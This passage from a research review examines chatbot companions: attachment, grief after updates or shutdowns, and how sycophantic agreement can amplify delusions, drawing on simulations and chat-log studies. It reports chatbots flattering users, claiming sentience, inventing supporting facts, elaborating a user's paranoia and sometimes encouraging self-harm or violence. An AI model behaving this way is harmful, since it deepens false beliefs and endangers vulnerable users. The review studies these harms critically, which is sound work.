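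The analogy between cults and chatbots holds moderately well for contact with people who have been through something similar. A former Moonie could tell Hassan things about Moon, but a former ChatGPT user knows nothing about another user's theory. The chatbot may have used the same phrasing with both users, though. Nicholls recognized his own experience in Brooks's from such phrasing, and the Human Line Project's support group depends on this kind of recognition.

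Helping former cult members rebuild their lives is also a moderately good model for helping chatbot users, at least those whose mission had taken over their days. Someone who has spent months believing he would save the world goes back to an ordinary job, or to no job. Friends can help by giving him something useful to do and by staying around beyond the first week. The Swedish interviews suggest that this period can be dangerous, although most of the people interviewed had lost an entire community, which chatbot users usually have not.

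Exit counseling for cults is a weaker analogy because nobody has shown that it works and because a counselor can't study a chatbot's doctrine in advance. The counselor would have to read the chat logs with the user and look for the points where the chatbot simply agreed. Questions may be more useful before someone is deeply involved. A friend might ask, "What would you do if it told you to stop talking to your family?" If the chatbot later says that, the person will at least have thought about it while they could still discuss it calmly.

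The record of deprogramming is a reason not to confiscate a healthy adult's phone or lock him out of his account. He can get another phone, and he may stop telling his family anything. But an acute psychotic episode or a risk of suicide calls for emergency medical care, under legal safeguards that were absent when deprogrammers kidnapped cult members.

Waiting for people to leave on their own is the weakest of these analogies, even though most of Barker's recruits did. They had up to two years to change their minds, whereas Brooks was exhausted after three and a half weeks.

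## Research on parasocial ties and attachment

Someone who gives up an AI companion, or loses it in an update, loses a figure that never knew them, whereas someone who leaves a cult or a controlling partner leaves other people. Researchers have studied such one-sided ties since the 1950s, first among radio and television audiences.

### From television hosts to companions that reply

In 1956 Donald Horton and Richard Wohl described how broadcasters created "intimacy at a distance". A host looked into the camera, chatted as if with a friend and paused where a viewer might answer. Regular viewers came to feel they knew him, though he had never heard of them. Horton and Wohl called such ties parasocial and thought most were harmless. They considered a tie a disorder only when it replaced a person's social life and defied objective reality. Those two conditions resemble the isolation and delusion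 that clinicians now worry about in users of AI companions.

Favorite television programs can stand in for company, at least briefly. Derrick, Gabriel and Hugenberg found in 2009 that people turned to these programs when lonely and felt less lonely while watching. In one experiment, participants recalled a fight with someone close, and those who then wrote about a favorite program had smaller drops in mood and self-esteem. The experiment covered only minutes, so it doesn't show whether people who comfort themselves this way end up seeing less of their friends.

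Losing a parasocial tie hurts some people more than others. After the last episode of *Friends* in 2004, Keren Eyal and Jonathan Cohen surveyed 279 students. Students with stronger ties to their favorite character reported more distress, as did lonelier students. In an earlier survey of 381 Israeli adults, Cohen found that people who tend to fear rejection expected to be most upset by losing a favorite character.

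Unlike a television character, an AI companion answers its user and remembers past conversations. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on altered or lost companions, describes this as a simulated two-way tie. Fans can rewatch a canceled series unchanged, but a companion's old chats survive only as a transcript, and after an update the companion may answer differently under the same name and face.

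### Four tests of attachment

Attachment theory provides a stricter way to judge how deep the tie goes. John Bowlby developed it to explain the bond between infants and their caregivers, and later researchers extended it to adults. A toddler at a playground shows the four signs of attachment. She stays near her father (seeking closeness), runs to him when she falls (safe haven), tries the slide because he is there (secure base), and cries when he leaves (distress at separation). The signs have to occur together, so a phone isn't an attachment figure just because its owner checks it all day and is upset when it breaks.

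Researchers disagree about how well this standard fits chatbot users. According to the review *Human-AI attachment*, some scholars argue that work on chatbots has drifted from the classic definition of attachment and should follow it strictly. Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School thinks companions pass even the strict tests. His 2026 paper, *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, argues that users show all four signs, often strongly.

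The evidence differs considerably from one sign to the next. On closeness, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 101 people from Replika forums on Reddit. Respondents felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, but less close than to a close relative. They also felt about as close to colleagues as to apps and brands, which suggests they were unusually withdrawn. In a similar study that De Freitas describes, ChatGPT users ranked the chatbot below every human relationship.

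The evidence that AI companions comfort people in distress is stronger. One GPT-4o user quoted in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) wrote that the chatbot "calms me down whenever I feel down or depressed". De Freitas also cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily relieved loneliness. But comfort alone doesn't establish attachment, because a hot bath or a favorite program can also comfort people.

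De Freitas concedes that, of the four tests for attachment, the secure base has the weakest evidence. That evidence consists mostly of signs that companion use carries over into the rest of life, such as teenagers practicing conversations with a chatbot. Some definitions avoid this problem by leaving out the secure base. *Human-AI attachment* describes a definition that requires only seeking the AI when upset, distress at separation, and a consistent sense of safety or comfort. Researchers who use it will find attachment more often than those who apply all four tests.

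None of these studies shows all four signs together in the same users, so it remains unproven that companions are attachment figures in the strict sense. People's feelings for them can still be strong. For families, the secure-base test may be the most useful of the four, since it concerns whether the person does more or less in the outside world because of the companion. In a Reddit post, one user credited a companion with giving them the confidence to come out as transgender and begin transitioning. They then ended the relationship to avoid spending their life "hiding in a digital space". Someone who feels just as comforted but has stopped going out would fail the test.

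### Why some users may bond more strongly

De Freitas calls AI companions "hyper attachment" objects because they combine seven features, including empathy, validation and constant availability, that other objects of attachment have only in part. A pet is available and doesn't judge, but it can't discuss a bad day. A friend can, but is sometimes asleep, busy or critical. This comparison is an argument, and no one has measured how much each feature adds to the bond.

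The seventh feature, a companion's apparent need for care, is the most original part of the case. People have a drive to give care as well as to seek it, and a companion that appears sad or frightened can arouse it. A user who leaves then gives up a source of comfort and also abandons someone who seems to need help. This fits the case of a woman Chen and Hiniker interviewed, whose companion asked every morning whether she really loved him. Knox and colleagues cite Replika users who described "guilt and shame" about deleting or neglecting a companion. If De Freitas is right, people who feel responsible for a companion should withdraw more from others than people who only seek comfort from it. This is still a prediction, but it gives designers a reason to remove a companion's pleas for care while keeping its warmth.

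People also differ in how they attach to others. Those high in attachment anxiety fear rejection and want a lot of closeness, while those high in avoidance find closeness uncomfortable. A chatbot might appeal to both, since it never leaves and requires no real intimacy. PsyPost's *People with attachment anxiety are more vulnerable to problematic AI use* describes a questionnaire study linking attachment anxiety to problematic use, which includes trying and failing to cut back. Anxious people may rely more on chatbots, or chatbots may make their users more anxious, as De Freitas suggests may happen when updates keep changing a companion's behavior.

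Avoidant users, by contrast, may use a chatbot so they don't have to open up to other people. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Attachment Styles and AI Chatbot Interactions Among College Students*, interviewed seven students who were in romantic relationships and used ChatGPT several times a week. The securely attached students used it alongside the people they relied on, and one called it "a tool I use to help me get my thoughts together". An avoidant student said it might be "a crutch so I don't have to be vulnerable to another human being". The students chose their own attachment style after a short explanation, and none chose the anxious one, so the study illustrates this difference but doesn't test it. It still suggests that having a partner isn't enough to protect someone who takes every painful subject to the chatbot instead.

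### Three losses

Separation is the easiest of the four signs to study, because companies have repeatedly changed or shut down companions that people were using.

On February 3, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. Replika's owner, Luka, then removed erotic role-play for users everywhere without warning. Companions that used to flirt back now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. In late March, Luka let people who had joined before February return to the old version.

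De Freitas and colleagues analyzed 12,793 posts from Replika forums in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day, and positive ones from 24 to 60. The total number of posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of posts. The team found no similar shift toward negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a different Replika update, so the removal is the likely cause. But some of these people were simply angry customers, as posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321. The researchers also read 100 posts that software had labeled sad, and in 40 of them users tied their sadness to the complete loss of the companion.

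To separate grief from disappointment, the team asked 120 Replika users to imagine permanently losing various things. Users expected losing their Replika to disappoint them about as much as losing a favorite app (both scored 75 out of 100). But they expected to mourn their Replika more than any other technology, scoring it 64, compared with 75 for a pet. These users were probably more devoted than most, because Replika's chief executive helped recruit them through official channels. They were also predicting their feelings, not reporting how they felt after a real loss.

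Some Replika users moved to a rival app, Soulmate, which closed later the same year with a few days' notice. Scientific American reports that Jaime Banks of Syracuse University saw users discussing the closure online and got ethics approval for a study within about a day. Banks collected written answers from 58 users, most of whom described the loss as a literal or metaphorical death. According to Syracuse University, a few were merely disappointed and others were "deeply distraught". Futurism describes one user who held a farewell ritual the day before the closure, and another who spent the remaining time questioning his companion so that he could imitate it on a different app.

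The third loss came in two steps. In August 2025, OpenAI abruptly replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. After protests it brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced in early 2026 that it would withdraw access that February. Users called the newer models "cold," "robotic," and "soulless," according to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026). One user who had named a companion Rui wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), which examines posts from around the first switch, found language of attachment in 78.4% of Japanese posts and 38.2% of English ones. People who post about the switch are not typical users, so these figures don't measure how common attachment was among all users.

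De Freitas reports that the Replika change provoked more sadness and more signs of poor mental health than the GPT-5 switch. That makes sense if more Replika users had come for a relationship. After both changes, signs of poor mental health were more common among people who wrote about the chatbot as someone they were attached to.

Together these events leave little doubt that losing a companion causes some users real distress. It is much less clear how many users are affected, and for how long. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues found only 14 suitable studies, in which the reports of anxiety, depression or withdrawal came largely from what users wrote or told interviewers, without formal diagnoses.

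### How abrupt removal does harm

Suddenly removing a companion takes away a person's usual source of comfort just when they need it. A man who has learned to calm himself by talking to a companion every night can't turn to it when its loss upsets him. The company also removes it for everyone at once, including users who are in crisis that week.

After an update, the app still opens and the companion still replies, so the user may also be unable to tell whether the old character has gone for good. Psychologists call this ambiguous loss. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) studied it in *"Death" of a Chatbot* by closely reading about 800 Reddit posts. Users who thought a change was reversible often tried repeatedly to undo it. One kept feeding archives of old conversations into the chatbot to revive a companion, watched "her" fail each time, and described being unable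 to stop "this cyclical sequence of pain". Users who considered the loss final more often reflected on it and moved on.

Friends may not recognize the loss as a reason to grieve. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) calls the result disenfranchised grief, meaning grief that other people discourage someone from expressing. Friends who would call and bring food if a man's wife died may joke when he says that his Replika has died, and he may not tell them the next time he has trouble.

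Abrupt safety measures can also backfire. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that some users saw their companion as a captive of new safeguards and asked others how to get around the restrictions. People who move to another app may get weaker protections. They may also lose a second companion, as those who moved from Replika to Soulmate did.

This does not mean that time away from chatbots is generally harmful. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, two weeks without AI assistants made people less lonely. But the participants had agreed to stop, knew when they could start again, and mostly used AI for practical tasks.

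### What may soften a loss

Having other people to turn to is the most plausible protection, although the evidence for it is thin. One Reddit user who gave up a companion made strict rules, including no "one last message" and no replacement character, but wrote that what mattered most was that "I did not stay alone in my own head with it." Many Soulmate users supported one another in forums, which can offer sympathy that friends don't. But forum members may also swap methods for bringing the companion back, which would prolong the search for it.

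Knowing that the tie is one-sided seems to give people only limited protection. Alcívar Ponce and colleagues note that some users cope by reminding themselves that the companion is artificial. But one married man knew all along that his companion, who played a loyal female knight, was "just lines of code". He deleted the app because it was taking over his thoughts, and he still felt "broken". Poonsiriwong and colleagues found the most intense grief among users who spoke of their companion as a person, but these users may have been more attached to begin with. All seven students in Lin and Hou's study recognized the chatbot's limits, yet some told it things they kept from their partners.

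Choosing to end the relationship appears to help users. Those who chose to leave wrote more often as if the matter were closed, and asked for less help, than those who did not choose the ending. But they had also decided they were ready, unlike people who lose a companion in an update. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if relatives or a company pressed someone to "choose" to leave.

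Companies could also let users go back to the earlier version. De Freitas and colleagues tested this with 320 companion users, some of whom imagined that an update had made their companion cold and rejecting. Expected mourning averaged 51 out of 100 without a way back and 39 with one, compared with 8 among users who imagined no change and had no such option. This result is compatible with the finding that hope of reversal traps people, because the experiment offered a button that works, while the Reddit users were looking for a fix that might not exist. Restoring a model helps only until the company withdraws it again, as the GPT-4o case shows, so a company that offers a return should say how long it will last.

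Warning users before a change gives them time to say goodbye, save their chats and arrange other support. Soulmate's users had a few days' notice, and some used the time well, but many were still distraught. We can't tell how much the notice helped without comparing them to a similar group that had none.

Knox and colleagues suggest that companions could end relationships gradually by requiring less attention over time, proposing longer breaks or reaching the end of a story. They cite the Tamagotchi, a 1990s virtual pet. Neglected ones died, which upset children, but some well-tended ones grew up, found a partner and moved away. Poonsiriwong and colleagues have designed screens in which a companion, drawn as a cloud, proposes an ending and reviews what the user has practiced with real people. They have not shown that this reduces grief. A touching farewell could make the companion seem more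 alive, so a plain schedule of shorter sessions might work better for some people.

Events in China may allow a better test of how advance notice affects users. Sixth Tone reports that two large chatbots dropped their companion features on July 15, 2026, when new rules against services that induce emotional dependence took effect. Alibaba's Qwen shut them down at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users until October 15 to move their characters to a sister app. Researchers could follow both groups and compare how people fared with three months' notice and with none, provided they accounted for differences between the groups.

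## Models of how agreement becomes delusion

Attachment helps explain why people keep going back to a companion, but not how its agreement could turn a hunch into a firm false belief. Psychiatrists have looked for an explanation in rare cases of two people who share a delusion, and cognitive scientists have simulated a user talking to a flattering chatbot. This work can show that a mechanism is possible, but it can't establish how often it operates in real users.

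### Shared delusion between two people

A mother and daughter in Geneva lived in near-total isolation for ten years and came to share delusions of persecution. *Shared Psychotic Disorder in Old Age* (Schopfer and Eshmawey, 2022) describes the case as *folie à deux* ("madness of two"), which the French psychiatrists Lasègue and Falret identified in 1877. In their account, one person (the primary) develops a delusion and passes it on to someone close (the secondary).

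The traditional treatment is to separate the pair, on the theory that the secondary will then recover. The evidence for separation is thin, so it gives little support for taking the chatbot away from a deluded user. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006), in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*, reviewed 42 pairs from reports published between 1993 and 2005. Doctors used separation alone for eight of the secondaries and combined it with medication for 13. Twelve secondaries had another diagnosis, such as schizophrenia or depression, and might have become ill without the primary. Suresh Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005), in *Folie à deux*, conclude that most patients need several treatments.

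The Geneva doctors put the two women in separate wards and gave them medication and supportive therapy. The mother recovered and the daughter partly recovered, but because they received all three together, nobody can tell how much the separation helped. According to *Folie à deux* (Andrea, Zsuzsanna and Ibolya Anna, 2026), treated cases are so rare that there is still too little information about prognosis.

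Isolation is the most consistent feature of these cases. Arnone and colleagues found it in 64% of their pairs, and an earlier review of cases going back to 1942 found it in 84%. But isolation was part of the classic description, so doctors may have been more likely to recognize the condition in isolated pairs, or to record isolation. Neither review had a comparison group of isolated pairs who stayed well.

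It is also unclear who the primary would be when one of the pair is a chatbot. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that calling the chatbot the primary attributes psychosis to a machine, and notes that the current diagnostic manuals no longer list *folie à deux* as a separate disorder. The answer affects how much we should expect separating the user from the chatbot to help. In *Delusions of a Magic Man Shared by Codependent Twin Sisters*, doctors separated the twins and gave both antipsychotics. The secondary improved markedly, but the primary improved only slowly. A user who had the delusion before the chatbot began agreeing with it resembles the primary, whom separation was never supposed to cure. Most of the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis fit that description. *The Parallel Consultation* describes restricting chatbot use as a recommendation based on expert opinion, which has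 not yet been shown to improve outcomes.

### A loop between user and chatbot

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Technological folie à deux*, keep the old name but describe a process that runs in both directions, which they call "bidirectional belief amplification". For example, a man tells a chatbot that he suspects his colleagues. The chatbot adapts to his message and agrees, which makes him more suspicious. His next message expresses more suspicion, and the chatbot adapts to that too.

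They tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations of ten turns each. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played a user with a set level of paranoia, who began by saying that colleagues hadn't invited him to lunch. A second copy played the chatbot and was told to adopt one of six personas, from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third rated the paranoia in each message from 1 to 10. Paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's next message (coefficient 0.450), and the chatbot's paranoia predicted the user's (0.374).

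Multiplying the two coefficients suggests that if the user's paranoia rises by one point, roughly 0.17 of a point comes back to him through the chatbot. This influence alone would soon fade, so for a spiral to occur, the user and chatbot must each also retain much of their earlier paranoia. The simulation is weak evidence about people, since the same language model played the user, the chatbot and the judge, and some of the chatbots were told to feed paranoia. Researchers have since begun to estimate mutual influence from real conversations. Dohnány and colleagues call many aspects of their proposal speculative.

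Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, treat *folie à deux* only as a metaphor, because a chatbot has no beliefs to pass on. They propose an "amplification spiral", a term they take from people who have been through one. Its three parts are linguistic alignment, hyperpersonalized generation and sycophancy. In linguistic alignment, the chatbot copies the form of the user's language. They cite a test in which 16 language models adapted to their conversation partners in reply length and in the use of small words such as "the" and "of". In hyperpersonalized generation, the chatbot builds new material out of the user's history and ideas.

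An exchange from the Soelberg case shows how the last two differ. Soelberg, who later killed his mother, asked ChatGPT to scan a receipt for Chinese food for hidden messages. It replied "Great eye," which is sycophancy. It then purported to find references to his mother, an ex-girlfriend, intelligence agencies and a demonic sigil, which went beyond agreement by giving him new things to fear. If Augustin and colleagues are right, making a chatbot less flattering would remove only part of the spiral. Shorter conversations or less memory might then also help by giving the chatbot less personal material to build on.

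There is some evidence for each of the three parts, but none yet that they combine to produce delusions. As Augustin and colleagues acknowledge, the spiral also doesn't explain why only a minority of users are affected, so a full account would have to include factors such as sleep loss, drug use and a family history of psychosis.

Hamilton Morrin of King's College London led the most prominent clinical review, published in The Lancet Psychiatry in March 2026. It synthesizes 20 cases from the media, according to a summary by Augustin and colleagues, who include Morrin. The recurring themes were spiritual awakening, a sentient AI and romantic attachment. Users typically began with ordinary tasks, drifted away from shared standards of evidence, and eventually acted on their beliefs. Morrin called the effect "a sort of echo chamber for one" in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*,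 which covered an earlier version of the review with 17 cases.

The review rests on press reports, so its conclusion is suitably cautious. In a passage quoted in Slashdot's *New Study Raises Concerns About AI Chatbots Fueling Delusional Thinking*, Morrin writes that AI may reinforce delusions and grandiose ideas, especially in people already prone to psychosis. One safeguard the review proposes is a digital advance statement, in which patients state while they are well how they want chatbot use handled if they become ill.

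Delusions have always drawn on the media of their time, but Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, think the new danger is that a chatbot answers the user. Its answers can also break the loop in which agreement strengthens a delusion. To illustrate good practice, they give a sample conversation in which the chatbot acknowledges the user's distress, offers another explanation and encourages him to seek help, but the example doesn't test whether such replies work.

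### A perfect reasoner and a flattering bot

These accounts leave open whether agreement alone could mislead someone who reasons well. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question with a simulated user who always updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies the odds of a belief by how many times more likely the new evidence would be if the belief were true than if it were false.

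In one of their examples, the user is unsure whether vaccines are safe, and in fact they are. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion. The more she believes that vaccines are dangerous, the more likely she is to say so.
2. The bot privately draws two facts. One might be a study that found no link between vaccines and autism, and the other a child's severe allergic reaction.
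3. The bot reports one fact. An impartial bot picks at random. A sycophantic bot picks whatever best supports the opinion she has just stated, and in some versions it can invent a fact.
4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

The simulated user starts out 50% confident in each possibility. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of pointing to the truth and a 2/5 chance of pointing to the false belief. If the false belief were true, these chances would swap. So a fact that supports the false belief multiplies the user's odds on that belief by (3/5)/(2/5), or 1.5, and a fact that opposes it divides them by 1.5. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% in steps of ten points and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. They counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% confident in the false belief.

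The first user modeled didn't know that bots could be sycophantic. When the bot was allowed to lie, the rate of catastrophic spirals rose from almost zero with an impartial bot to one half with a fully sycophantic one. Even 10% sycophancy raised the rate significantly. A bot that made up facts at random caused fewer spirals than one that made up what the user wanted to hear, so flattery added to the harm caused by false information.

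Chandra and colleagues then tried two protections. Restricting the bot to true facts made spirals rarer, but the rate still rose with sycophancy because the bot could choose which facts to mention. The second protection was to forewarn the user that the bot might be sycophantic, and she estimated how sycophantic it was as the conversation went on. She spiraled much less often than the naive user, but still significantly more often than with an impartial bot when 10 to 50% of replies were sycophantic. At 60% and above, her risk fell because such heavy flattery was easy to spot. Chandra and colleagues cite an estimated rate of 50 to 70% for leading models. With both protections, spirals were still rarer than among naive users. But the bot restricted to true facts misled the forewarned user more often than one that could invent facts, probably because selective truth is harder to detect than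 invention.

### What outside contact does to the odds

The following example is not from Chandra and colleagues, but it uses their numbers to show why other people might protect a user. Starting from even odds, she needs 12 more supporting facts than opposing ones to pass 99 to 1, since $1.5^{12}$ is about 130 and $1.5^{11}$ only about 86. How quickly she gets there depends on how often the bot's replies support the false belief:

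| Bot | When she voices the false belief | When she voices the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Impartial | 40% | 40% |
| Truthful but always sycophantic | 64% | 16% |
| Free to lie and always sycophantic | 100% | 0% |

The truthful sycophant can report a fact that supports the false belief 64% of the time because it has two facts to choose from. It has to report an opposing fact only if both facts oppose the belief, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time.

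If she keeps voicing the false belief, the truthful sycophant gives her 0.64 − 0.36 = 0.28 more supporting facts than opposing ones per round, and she passes 99% after about 43 rounds on average. Suppose she also hears from impartial people, whose observations each support the false belief 40% of the time and oppose it 60% of the time, a net movement of 0.20 toward the truth. She then needs 0.28/0.20 = 1.4 outside observations per round to offset the sycophant's effect.

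One round is a single chatbot reply, so a user who gets 50 replies in an evening would need 70 outside observations. With ten replies, she would need 14. Talking less with the chatbot and talking more with other people both help, because the effect depends on the ratio of outside observations to chatbot replies.

A single outside observation can also carry much more weight than one of these facts. If an expert's test is 20 times more likely to fail when a theory is wrong than when it is right, one failure cancels about seven supporting facts. Gemini's verdict on Allan Brooks's mathematics may have worked this way. But a friend who just says the theory sounds exciting, or a forum of people who share it, would add to the drift.

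The timing of outside contact matters too, because a friend who disagrees early may need to supply far less evidence than one who finds out months later. In the simulation, the user sometimes voices the truth, and the truthful sycophant then supports it, moving her toward it by 0.68 per round. The pulls toward the truth and toward the false belief balance when she is about 71% confident in the false belief. Below that point she tends to drift back to the truth, and above it she tends to drift further toward the false belief. Three supporting facts in a row are enough to take her past that point, from 50% to 77%.

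A warning works less directly, because the user still has to judge whether this particular bot is flattering her. The truthful sycophant supports her false belief 64% of the time. If the belief were true, an impartial bot would support it 60% of the time. As long as she keeps voicing the same opinion, she can hardly tell these situations apart, because she would need about 600 replies for the gap to reach two standard errors.

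The modeled user would learn more by arguing against her own belief. The sycophantic bot would then support the opposite view 84% of the time, whereas an impartial bot would do so only 40% of the time if her original belief were true. A real user could open a new chat with memory turned off, present the theory as a stranger's idea and say he doubts it. If the chatbot now criticizes the theory as strongly as it praised it the night before, its praise was weak evidence for the theory. The calculation supports using this check, but it can't show that deluded users would try it or accept the result.

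Still, a warning greatly helps a perfect reasoner. If she accurately models how the bot chooses its replies, she will rarely be 99% confident of something false. Her chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible, is at most 1 in 99, compared with up to 1 in 2 for the naive user.

Ordinary warnings are unlikely to work so well. Someone who reads that chatbots can be too agreeable doesn't learn which replies to discount, or by how much. Chandra and colleagues note that Brooks kept spiraling even after he came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy. So did Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, took more ketamine on a chatbot's advice and cut ties with his family.

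### How far real users differ

Starting at 50% is reasonable for someone who doubts a vaccine, but not for someone who wonders whether he has broken the world's encryption. If he gave that idea one chance in a million at first, he would need 46 net confirmations instead of 12. In the simulation he would also hardly ever voice the idea, so a sycophant would hardly ever get to support it. Real people may bring up an idea because it excites them, even if they think it is unlikely. Chandra and colleagues found that a stronger initial belief in the truth made spirals rarer but did not change which conditions were worse. The model is therefore better at explaining how a plausible hunch becomes a firm belief than how an outlandish idea gets started.

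Other simplifications probably understate the danger. The model gives the chatbot only two facts to choose from, far fewer than a real chatbot has. With five, a truthful sycophant could support the false belief 92% of the time, and canceling the drift would take about 4.2 outside observations per round. The model also has only two hypotheses, so evidence against the false one is always evidence for the truth. In a real conversation, the chatbot can answer an objection with a new version of the story.

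Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, ordinary people probably are too. That is a fair inference about reasoning ability, and real users have weaknesses that the simulated one lacks. For example, they may count the same point twice when a chatbot rephrases it. But the naive user in the simulation is also unusually trusting, because she assumes that the bot is impartial and never learns otherwise. She also doesn't stop at 99% confidence because she is bored or has to go to work. Someone who is bad at probability but distrusts chatbots would be safer than this simulated user.

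The model also leaves out emotion. In *Philosophical vertigo with artificial intelligence*, Pollak, Morrin and Shanahan (2026) treat a chatbot's reply as testimony and suggest that persona, memory and warmth increase the weight people give it. If a lonely user let each supportive reply double the odds instead of multiplying them by 1.5, seven net confirmations would be enough. But warmth might also add weight to a companion's disagreement, so a warm, honest companion could protect a user better than a cold one, though Pollak and colleagues offer the whole idea as a hypothesis.

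Sleep loss may act at the same point. Dohnány and colleagues note that people with psychosis tend to reach confident beliefs on little evidence, perhaps because they give new information too much weight. If several sleepless nights have a similar effect, each flattering reply would shift a user's beliefs more than it would if they were well rested. The simulation can't test this, so it provides no evidence for or against protecting sleep, which looked important in several of the clinical cases.

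The simulated user also never becomes deluded in the clinical sense. Even at 99% confidence she responds to evidence, and 12 net opposing facts would bring her back to even odds. A delusion, by definition, does not yield to evidence like this. The model therefore fits Brooks, who gave up his theory after a second chatbot contradicted it, much better than the hospital patients whose beliefs faded with sleep and medication. Augustin and colleagues similarly think conspiracy beliefs and cults are better comparisons than schizophrenia for previously healthy users. Outside disagreement is most likely to help while a person can still change their mind. After that, a friend can probably do more by getting them to a doctor.

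## What chat logs show

Chat logs record what users wrote, how the chatbot replied, and in what order, all of which researchers have to assume in a simulation. Four studies published in 2026 analyze real logs. They cover very different groups of users, so their figures can appear to conflict without contradicting each other.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 391,562 messages from 19 people who, by their own or their relatives' account, suffered psychological harm from a chatbot. Some participants came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. The team left out logs without any sign of delusion, so the study can describe delusional conversations but can't show how common they are. It also relies heavily on a few participants, one of whom supplied nearly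 a third of the messages.

The team wrote 28 codes, each a yes-or-no question about a single message. Six concern sycophancy, including whether the chatbot praises the user or explains away contrary evidence. Four cover romantic interest and friendship expressed by the user or the chatbot. Eight cover delusional content, including whether the chatbot claims to be sentient and whether the user treats it as a person. Another eight concern suicide, self-harm and violence, and two cover whether the user mentions feeling isolated or having a psychiatric diagnosis.

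There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash score each one, along with the three messages before it. To check the scores, three people judged each of 560 messages by hand. Gemini agreed moderately with the majority (kappa 0.566), slightly less than the human raters agreed with one another (0.613). Most of its errors were false positives. The majority rejected 116 of the 299 messages Gemini flagged, while Gemini missed only 8 of the 191 that the majority counted as matches.

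Some of the study's figures are much more reliable than others. The study flagged 21.2% of chatbot messages as claiming or implying that the chatbot was sentient, and raters confirmed 13 of the 14 flagged examples they checked. It flagged 37.5% as attributing grand importance to the user or the user's ideas, but the raters confirmed only 4 of 13. If those 13 are typical, the true share is closer to 12%.

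Moore and colleagues report markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of chatbot messages, though the figure is above 70% in a chart that averages across participants. These markers include more than flattery. One of the most common, at 36.3%, was restating what the user had just said, which a good therapist also does. The study had no set of ordinary chats for comparison, so it is unclear whether these users met more sycophancy than other users. Where the researchers could identify the model, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, which was notorious for sycophancy.

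Romance and claims of sentience tended to appear together. A chatbot that answers "I love you too" also implies that it can feel love. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a claim of sentience, it was apparently more than 50% longer. This doesn't establish that these messages keep people talking, because the comparison controls for how far through the conversation a message comes. A message halfway through with 500 still to follow, for example, must belong to a conversation of about 1,000. So the result mostly shows that romance and claims of sentience occur in long conversations. People who have fallen in love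 with a chatbot may write to it more.

Some participants in the study were in love with the chatbot, while others treated it as a fellow inventor and believed they had discovered fantastic technologies together. A safeguard designed to detect only romantic attachment would miss the second group.

Two of the researchers read every message that Gemini had flagged as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 as suicidal and 82 as violent. Chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of the suicidal cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 9.9%. They discouraged violence in only 16.7% of the violent cases and encouraged it in a third, although the paper elsewhere gives 17% for encouragement. The encouragement figures are uncertain, since the raters confirmed only 3 of 10 flagged examples each for self-harm and violence. Gemini overcounted discouragement of violence by as much,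 so the true rate may be below 16.7%.

### How user and chatbot influence each other

*The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) uses logs from the same 19 people to examine whether the chatbot changed what the user believed, a question that counting messages can't answer. The study classified each message only by whether it endorsed a delusion. 15.3% of users' messages and 28.6% of chatbots' messages did.

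In their statistical model, each delusional message makes later ones more likely, and this effect fades. Influence can run from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, or from either one to their own later messages. Along each route, one delusional message raises the log-odds that the affected party's $n$th message from then on will be delusional by

$$\beta e^{-\lambda n}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the influence and $\lambda$ is how fast it fades. The effects of several messages add up. Putting the study's average estimates into this formula gives the factor by which one delusional message multiplies the odds of another:

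| Influence | Next message | Third message | Fifth message |
|---|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 3.5 | 1.06 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot on user | 1.7 | 1.10 | 1.02 |
| User on own messages | 2.1 | 1.53 | 1.27 |
| Chatbot on own messages | 2.6 | 1.74 | 1.38 |

Users influenced chatbots strongly but very briefly. Chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first and lasted a little longer, but it had also nearly disappeared by the fifth message. Each party's own earlier messages did much more to sustain delusional talk, especially the chatbot's. Chatbots endorsed delusions so often that the effect of one endorsement usually hadn't faded before the next. In about a quarter of chatbot messages, the chatbot's own earlier statements had raised the odds of a delusional reply more than sevenfold. The same was true of only 2.8% of user messages.

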